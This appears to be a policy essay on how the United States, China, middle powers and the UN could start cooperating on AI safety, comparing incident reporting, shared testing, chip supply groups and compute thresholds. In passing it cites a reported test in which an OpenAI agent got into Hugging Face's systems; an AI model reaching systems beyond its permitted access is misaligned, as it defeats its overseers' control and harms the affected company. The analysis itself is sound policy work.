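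The first part of this advice would help with incident reports, because two countries can use the same form without passing the same law. The second part is less useful for frontier safety, because limits on frontier AI are not among the shared priorities that Turbov lists, and cooperation on education or farming would not bring such limits closer. International bodies also tend to leave disputed subjects out of the documents they publish, so a study of those documents will find more agreement than exists among their members.

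McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. Concerns shared by both countries included the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. But the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and the American ones draw heavily on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, reaches a similar conclusion. It lists certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where competitors can cooperate with little to lose. The list is based partly on Bucknall and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

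Chinese institutions have contributed proposals through the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would place AI safety under the UN, with experts discussing routine risks and senior officials taking over the gravest ones. It recommends joint testing tools, but also an emergency mechanism that could suspend risky experiments or halt a model's deployment. Governments would find the power to halt deployment about as hard to accept as a limit on training. The framework does not specify which proposal should come first.

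The World Internet Conference's next report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), advises governments to start by exchanging testing methods and running joint evaluations, and to leave mutual recognition of results until later. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Neither report is an official Chinese position, but contributions from people at Alibaba, Tencent and a research academy under a Chinese ministry suggest that influential people in China find these subjects acceptable.

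### Seven candidates

Under an incident notification agreement, governments would tell each other when an AI system caused serious harm or nearly did. Each report would describe the event, the type of system and the severity, and give a contact. A report could reveal an unreleased model's abilities or an unfixed weakness, but a short form can leave most of that out. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* calls notification a relatively achievable goal, and in September 2026 Washington announced a notification channel with Beijing. The main drawback is that a government can keep an incident quiet, or never hear of it from the developer.

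An agreement on human control of nuclear weapons would require even less disclosure. Each government would promise that a person, not an AI system, will make any decision to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this in November 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that American and Chinese experts had already reached the same view in unofficial talks and had decided to compile a shared glossary of AI terms. But no nuclear power would let a rival inspect its command system, so neither side can check the promise. A new agreement would add little unless other nuclear powers joined or the parties defined human control more precisely.

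To prevent biological or cyber attacks, governments could warn each other about criminal groups and share the safeguards that block dangerous requests. Sharing detailed evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous, however. Cyber cooperation is probably harder than biological cooperation, because the US and Chinese governments both conduct hacking operations and neither would gain from a pandemic. After the two countries' presidents met in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said their governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an AI dialogue but does not quote the ministry on the protocol.

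That protocol could also cover the protection of model weights. Governments would exchange security standards and methods for outsiders to verify a company's defences without seeing the weights. But details of those defences would help thieves, who might include the other government's spies. The two governments share an interest in stopping criminals but not in stopping their own spies. Protection against theft is also irrelevant to open-weight models, which several leading Chinese developers release. Beijing might even see discussion of weight security as an attack on open release.

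To share testing methods, governments would exchange software, test questions and perhaps results from the same model. The network of testing institutes, which includes the United States and Britain but not China, already does some of this. Of the methods shared, techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are the most likely to help a rival. Cooperation could restart with an invitation to Chinese experts to compare methods on a model that is already public.

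Joint safety research would mean sharing methods for keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and possibly the computers to test them on. Some of these methods also improve models' performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner in AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that research links survived the breakdown in official cooperation partly because both countries face the same technical risks and the researchers have close professional ties. Private foundations also paid for much of the work, so it did not depend on government support. The essay concedes that the results rarely reach policymakers. Singapore has shown the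 clearest government interest, by hosting the scientists' meetings.

Limits on training would require the most disclosure. Governments would have to declare large data centres, major training runs and probably what the resulting models could do. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends exchanging data-centre locations and updates on capabilities to prepare for later limits. The locations could help a rival choose targets for sabotage, and the updates would reveal companies' plans. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urges the two governments to discuss the pace of development, but neither has publicly proposed limits to the other.

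### Comparing the candidates

The table scores each candidate from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). A high score for leakage means cooperation would reveal little. The first total counts all five tests equally, and the second counts leakage three times.

*Author's illustration. The scores are judgements, not measurements.*

| Candidate | Shared harm | Low leakage | Visible compliance | Useful alone | Helps later steps | Equal weights | Leakage × 3 |
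|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods of testing | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 19 | 25 |
| Incident notification | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 26 |
| Biological and cyber misuse | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 20 |
| Joint safety research | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 20 |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Limits on training | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

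With equal weights, shared testing ranks first because governments can repeat one another's tests and will need common measurements for almost any later agreement. If leakage gets triple weight, incident notification ranks first and human control of nuclear weapons rises from joint fifth to joint second. If leakage got more than four times the weight of the other criteria, the promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control would rank first, even though nobody can verify it and it does little to prepare for other agreements. A government that cares only about secrecy will therefore tend to choose agreements that require almost nothing of anyone.

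How a subject is defined can matter more than how the criteria are weighted. If the parties confined joint research to verification methods, its leakage score might rise from 2 to 4 and its value to later steps from 3 to 5. Its total would then be 20 with equal weights and 28 with leakage counted three times, the highest in both columns. Negotiators should therefore try removing the sensitive part of a subject before they drop the whole subject.

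By these measures, a sensible restart would combine incident notification with research on verification. Notification would give officials something to use immediately, and the research would prepare for limits without committing anyone to them. Shared testing could begin with reliability and false content, then move to dangerous skills if the parties came to trust each other.

### The objection that easy subjects miss the danger

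Critics can reply that these subjects are easy to agree on because they do not address the main danger. An incident report usually arrives after something has gone wrong, and a shared test does not stop a company from training a more dangerous model. Governments might also present a modest agreement as proof that they have dealt with the problem. The 1963 treaty partly supports the critics because it removed the most visible harm of nuclear testing and probably some of the public pressure to end testing.

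*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes that governments start with the main danger by agreeing to prevent a global catastrophe, and leave human rights and other disputed values out of the text. They would oversee the development of highly capable AI, set basic safety requirements and prepare a joint response to systems that misbehave. Bayer expects governments to feel they give up little by compromising, because the danger seems distant.

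Leaving out disputed values would make a text easier for both Washington and Beijing to accept. The rest of Bayer's July 2025 argument has weakened because catastrophe now seems less remote. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Bayer's proposal would also require access to the leading laboratories to oversee the development of the most capable AI, and both powers resist that kind of disclosure.

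A better answer to the critics is to choose an easy subject that removes a specific obstacle to a hard one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows, a country that cheats in secret can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. Each country keeps to the pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than that country gains from cooperating. In Gan's worked example, this condition holds until month 18.9. If both countries carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the pause can last until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how work on safety and verification, which limits no one at first, could make a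 later limit last longer.

An easy first step will not lead to harder ones by itself, as the critics say and Europe's experience with spillover showed. The nuclear powers took 22 years to get from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, far longer than AI negotiators can expect to have. A first agreement should therefore also commit its members to work on a harder problem. For example, a notification agreement could set up a joint technical group and give it a year to demonstrate a way to confirm how much compute a training run used.

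China should also help choose the subject. Tsinghua CISS observes that the United States has shaped many of the items proposed for the two countries' AI dialogue. If Beijing sees the first subject as an American choice, it may suspect, as Moscow did in 1946, that the purpose is to protect an American lead. The two governments could each propose one subject and begin work on both.

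## Choosing which countries start

Governments that agree on a first subject still have to decide which countries start. The United States and China could start alone, since they host most frontier developers. The few states that host frontier developers or supply their chips could also start, or a coalition of middle powers could. All 193 UN members could negotiate, which would give the result more authority but take far longer.

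| Starting group | What it controls | What it lacks | How it could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Most frontier developers and about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers | Mutual trust, and authority over other states | Open a working agreement to states that meet its conditions |
| States with frontier developers or chip supply | Nearly all production of advanced chips as well | An easy way to include both China and Taiwan | Admit new suppliers and new developers' home states |
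| Middle powers | Large markets, parts of the chip supply chain and neutral meeting places | Frontier developers, and unity | Persuade one or both leading powers to join a finished text |
| All UN members | Near-universal membership and the legitimacy that comes with it | Speed, enforcement and American support | Add duties, since almost every state already belongs |

According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

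The right group of countries also depends on the subject. Two governments can run an incident channel by themselves, but they cannot stop criminals in other countries from misusing an open-weight model.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second meeting followed. The two governments returned to the subject when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted there would be talks if China were ahead, and that he expected the rules to reflect American practices and values, which Washington would then take to the rest of the world. The visit led to plans for a dialogue, but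 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, expresses uncertainty about how much the new channels would achieve.

The dialogue was first held in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' existing mechanism for economic consultation. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

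President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of results. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), nearly matches the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. Both texts include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange by the end of November and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, but neither defines an incident.

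The Chinese list also includes a promised memorandum on military crisis communication. Defence officials from the two countries held a first working-group meeting on it in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it. An AI channel could also be cut off during a dispute unrelated to AI, which may be when the two sides most need it.

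On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails but does not explain what these are. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the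 technology under human control.

Bessent described a more specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI systems should not take major military actions autonomously. Neither government has included this understanding in a written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The 2024 promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control covered far less, but both governments included it in their published accounts.

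| Commitment | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written, September | Written, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written, September | Written, September |
| Military crisis communication | Pentagon statement on the first working-group meeting, November | Written, September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Absent from the September list |
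| AI guardrails | Trump's remarks, 20 November | Written promise of closer cooperation on AI, November |
| People involved in major military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Written call for human control of AI, with no mention of military systems |

The G20 summit meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The two will have urgent trade business because their tariff truce expires on 10 January. United Daily News reported that the second AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, so officials could have proposals ready for Miami. The most useful result would be a joint text that defines an incident and names the offices that will report one.

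This route has moved faster than any other in 2026, but it depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were both in charge, and Trump has two years left in office. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that frequent summits become valuable once they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The incident channel is not yet such an institution, because its scope and operation remain unclear.

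### How chip controls pull against the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department also wrote the new rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

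American officials see chip controls as part of safety policy. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he credits the same lead with making the talks possible. To Beijing, the controls look like an attempt to keep China behind, which makes it harder for China to accept any shared limit.

US export controls on chips could also make China less willing to report incidents. Suppose a Chinese developer loses control of a model that it trained on chips it was not supposed to have. A full report to Washington might reveal the hardware and lead to new sanctions, so the company would have a reason to hide the accident from its own government, and that government would have a reason to hide it from the Americans. Negotiators could reduce this problem by leaving hardware out of the reports and promising not to use them to enforce export rules,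 though the US Commerce Department might resist that promise.

Washington could also offer chip licences in return for safety commitments, but this would be politically difficult. Trump says he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. Democrats in the Congress that meets in January are likely to press for stricter controls, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The offer may also lose value. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they are allowed to buy, because they are developing their own.

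So far the dispute has not stopped the talks. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting called for cooperation on AI and did not mention chips. But because the dialogue is part of the trade mechanism, it could be disrupted if the truce ends in January. Moving the incident channel to a separate office, with its own staff and a standing instruction to keep the channel open, would give it some protection.

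### A group built around developers and chips

A slightly larger group could include the countries that frontier developers depend on. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. South Korea leads in memory chips, Japan supplies wafers and production equipment, and Taiwan manufactures most of the world's most advanced processors. Britain, home of Google DeepMind, and France, home of Mistral, would also have a claim to join. The group might have ten members and still cover almost all frontier models and the chips used to train them.

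Nuclear exporters formed a group of this kind after India's 1974 test. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. Its history shows that rivals can work together to control a supply chain if both want to stop the technology from spreading. The United States and China both want to keep AI technology from criminals and terrorists, but they don't share an interest in keeping chips from Chinese companies.

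Membership would be awkward for China. Almost everyone else in the group would be an American ally or partner, so China would probably insist that the group decide by consensus. It would also refuse to treat Taiwan as a state. APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum, avoided this problem in 1991 by admitting Taiwan as an economy, under the name Chinese Taipei. A safety agreement could do the same or deal directly with Taiwan's chipmakers.

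Without China, much of this group already exists. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the EU. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. These governments could add safety conditions to their cooperation. But the US created Pax Silica partly to resist Chinese pressure, and China would have good reason to see its safety rules as another form of export control.

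### The case for middle powers

Middle powers have at least three assets. The first is their markets. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that large American technology companies have already changed their behaviour to keep access to Europe. Second, middle powers hold important parts of the chip supply chain. Third, several of them are acceptable hosts for both the Americans and the Chinese. Singapore has hosted meetings of AI safety scientists, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit.

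They also have a strong reason to act. In June 2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Countries that rely on American AI learned that they could lose access at short notice because of a decision they had no part in.

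Leicht objects that these countries have neither the leverage nor the expertise to lead. The evidence on leverage mostly supports him. Brookings expects the capital spending of five American companies to exceed $700 billion in 2026, while the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion of public money for large AI computing centres. Europe has market power, but the EU has been reluctant to use it. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

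The chip supply chain offers more leverage in theory. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped selling production equipment, American chip supply would eventually suffer. But American export rules already cover some foreign equipment that contains American technology, and Washington could respond by restricting chips or cloud services or by threatening security ties. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their position as a threat. Their position could then give all sides a reason for restraint, but that is much weaker leverage than Leicht has in mind.

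Divisions among European governments make all of this harder. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and governments compete over where to put computing centres and which companies to support. A coalition with these divisions would have trouble holding together if Washington threatened its chip supply.

The objection that middle powers lack expertise is weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States and 35 in China, according to the South Korean government. Middle powers still know less than the leading companies about how frontier models are built, but they know enough to write a common form for reporting incidents, compare testing methods or work on verification.

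Middle powers need no leverage to offer neutral ground for talks, though the offer matters less while Trump and Xi are willing to visit each other. It would become more useful if their relationship broke down. Middle powers could therefore prepare the technical work and keep it going, as Spaak's committee did for the common market while ministers disagreed. They are poorly placed to impose limits on training because they host few frontier developers.

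### The United Nations and overlapping institutions

The best argument for the UN is that AI affects countries with no voice in smaller groups. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that a hundred states belonged to none. These states may see a rule that two powers write for themselves as a way to keep AI in a few hands, and they would have little reason to enforce it if developers or data centres moved to their territory.

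The UN has sometimes built strong law by starting with broad, shallow commitments. In 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding. Two binding treaties followed in 1966 and have shaped law around the world, but they did not enter into force until 1976, 28 years after the declaration.

The UN's AI work is moving faster than that, although it is still far from binding rules. Organisers spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first two-day Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group in those consultations to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. The next session is in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that. The United States is also an obstacle, since Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Shenzhen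 summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

One response is to stop looking for a single institution. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI raises too many different problems for one body. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members. These would do four jobs:

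- assess the science and share information
- develop common norms and standards
- spread the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries
- protect collective security against dangerous uses and systems.

This arrangement would let each group do what suits it. The UN could handle scientific assessment and access, where broad membership helps. Testing institutes could develop standards, and the United States and China could deal with the most serious security risks. If one body stalled, the others could continue. A participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra, instead of creating new ones.

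Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, is less comfortable with this view. In his review of a book by Matthijs Maas, who sees room for experiment and learning in overlapping institutions, he notes that Maas often writes about what "we" should do without identifying who has both the power and the incentive to do it. States can control markets and chips, but private companies decide which frontier models to build and when to release them. At a UN summit in 2024, governments committed to making their own digital laws comply with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

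Chesterman's criticism is another reason to include Washington and Beijing in any limits on frontier AI, since they can give orders to most of the companies concerned. He also thinks the main gap in global governance is the lack of red lines for AI that people could not control or contain. A collection of overlapping bodies can easily leave that gap open, because each can assume another will handle the hardest problem. Governments that rely on such a collection should therefore give the task of setting red lines to a named group, with a date for reporting back. The US–China dialogue is the obvious candidate, with the UN panel informing other states about the science.

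### Opening a small agreement to others

A bilateral agreement can become a wider one if its drafters plan for new members from the start. They have to decide who may apply, what an applicant must do, who approves the application and what members gain.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a useful model for deciding who can join an agreement and who has a say in its decisions. Twelve countries negotiated it, and any UN member may join, but a newcomer gets a say in decisions only after carrying out substantial research in Antarctica. Nearly 60 states have joined, and about half take part in decisions. An AI agreement could similarly let any state join but reserve votes on technical rules for those that host frontier developers, operate large data centres or run a capable testing institute.

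An incident notification agreement could set simple conditions for joining. An applicant would name an office that answers at any hour, require its developers to report serious incidents to that office, and protect other members' confidential information. Most middle powers could meet these conditions within a year or two. An agreement to limit training would need much stricter conditions, including inspections.

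Admitting new members by consensus is risky when two existing members are rivals. China has blocked India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016, and members of the Antarctic Treaty have failed to agree on giving Canada a say in decisions. In an AI agreement, Washington could block China's partners and Beijing could block American allies until no new country could join. Automatically admitting any state that meets published conditions would avoid this. The founders might accept this more readily if newcomers could not change the original rules without the consent of both.

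The benefits of membership need the most thought. If the United States and China prevent a dangerous AI system from escaping control, every country is safer, whether or not it joined the agreement. Other states can therefore benefit without accepting any duties, and they have little reason to join unless membership brings something extra.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, faced the same problem. About two dozen states signed it in September 1987. It restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive. In 1990 members created a fund to help developing countries comply. China and India joined within the next two years, and eventually every UN member did.

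Negotiators could also combine rewards with restrictions. Members might get joint training for inspectors, shared testing tools and an assurance that they would not lose access to frontier models without warning. Many Pax Silica signatories already want that assurance from Washington, according to Tanner and colleagues. Restrictions, such as denying chips to non-members, would be stronger but could push those states towards a rival group. Emergency warnings should go to all countries, members or not, because a country unaware of a dangerous system may help it spread.

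### The danger of rival clubs

Two groups are already competing for members. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be there. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI rather than an exclusive club. No Western countries and few African ones signed. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report, participants saw the organization as more of a display than a set of clear commitments. They also noted that China has helped other countries more through freely available models than through diplomacy.

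Washington has considered making countries choose between its AI initiatives and competing ones. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August 2026, to the 35 governments that signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June. According to the draft, a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover an independent project among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether officials had sent the letter or intended to.

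A split between the two clubs could prevent a safety regime from emerging, though it would not destroy an existing one, because neither club limits frontier AI. If each side developed its own incident forms, tests and security standards, a warning from one club might mean little to the other. Countries might also join whichever club had the weaker rules. A middle power that had to choose a side could no longer serve as neutral ground.

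Negotiators can reduce this risk by stating in any safety agreement that members may belong to other AI organisations. The United States and China could also use the same form for reporting incidents in their bilateral channel and each recommend it to its own partners, which would connect the two groups without merging them. Kazakhstan, which has signed up to both groups, will be an early test. If Washington lets it stay in both, other governments may feel free to work with either side on safety, but they will probably hesitate to join anything either power starts if Kazakhstan has to leave one.

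## Writing rules for developers that move fast and are widely spread

Whichever countries start will be regulating an industry that changes faster than diplomats usually work. The leading developers improve their models within months. Other developers then match them, and some release their models for anyone to download. A limit that suits the technology when drafted can be out of date before parliaments vote on it, so the treaty needs a way to update its limits.

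### The pace at the frontier

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They track progress by the model's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, dating back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

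OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, links these numbers to abilities. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving major open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken about 33 months at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one.

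That rate may not last. LessWrong forum commentator gw (2026) thinks OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once (*gw's Shortform*). OpenAI similarly credits mainly long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. But a burst of delayed progress gives governments no more warning than a lasting acceleration, so drafters should allow for both.

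Evidence from a second company is similar. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic also removed parts of the analysis before publication, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

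### How soon others catch up

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which run only on servers their developers control. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a closed model first scored as well to when the developer published the open model's weights. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December 2026 it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released.

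Three months is near the short end of the estimates of how far open-weight models lag. On its own capabilities index, the research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In October, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. An older comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide to real ability, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these figures leave out the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

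Some developers catch up by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House sharpened its accusations that Chinese firms were improperly distilling American models. It hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. Distillation complicates a treaty because a developer can acquire part of a capability by buying ordinary access to a stronger model, with a smaller training run than the original needed.

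Chinese laboratories have also rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. If that is right, rules on rented chips can slow a developer considerably but not stop it.

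### What is still concentrated

AI capabilities spread faster than the equipment used to develop them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips or host the largest AI supercomputers.

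Even running a leading open-weight model takes more hardware than most people have. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the Mozilla foundation suggests at least 64 specialised chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used.

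A treaty can reach chipmakers, owners of large data centres and a few leading companies. It has much less control over the many people who adapt a model after its release, and over developers who need less compute each year to reach the same result.

### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

Europe took almost 31 months to get from the French vote in August 1954 to the Treaties of Rome. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier. If AI negotiations took as long as Europe's and that lag held, a capability that only one company had when talks began would have been open to anyone for about 28 months by the time governments signed.

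Compute thresholds also become outdated, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, often 10²⁶. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, an illustrative rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes about 6 × 10²⁴ after 31 months, roughly one-seventeenth as many. A developer could then build an equally capable system and stay far below the threshold.

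The true rate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed twelvefold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and they had no access to companies' private methods, so the rate at the frontier may well be higher. The fastest rate in the table assumes that two years of progress, at threefold a year, happen in one.

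*Author's calculation. Only the first rate derives from an experiment.*

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over 31 months | Operations then needed for what first took 10²⁶ | Years until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 |
| 3-fold | 17-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 |
| 9-fold | 290-fold | 3 × 10²³ | 1.0 |

Some capable models already fall below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were below it, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion because they relied on this threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. At the threefold rate,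 the lower threshold would give regulators about two more years.

The disclosure worries people who want an agreement based on monitoring large computing clusters. Forum user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that some plans would let researchers publish better training methods freely, on the assumption that governments watch every cluster big enough to use them. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more.

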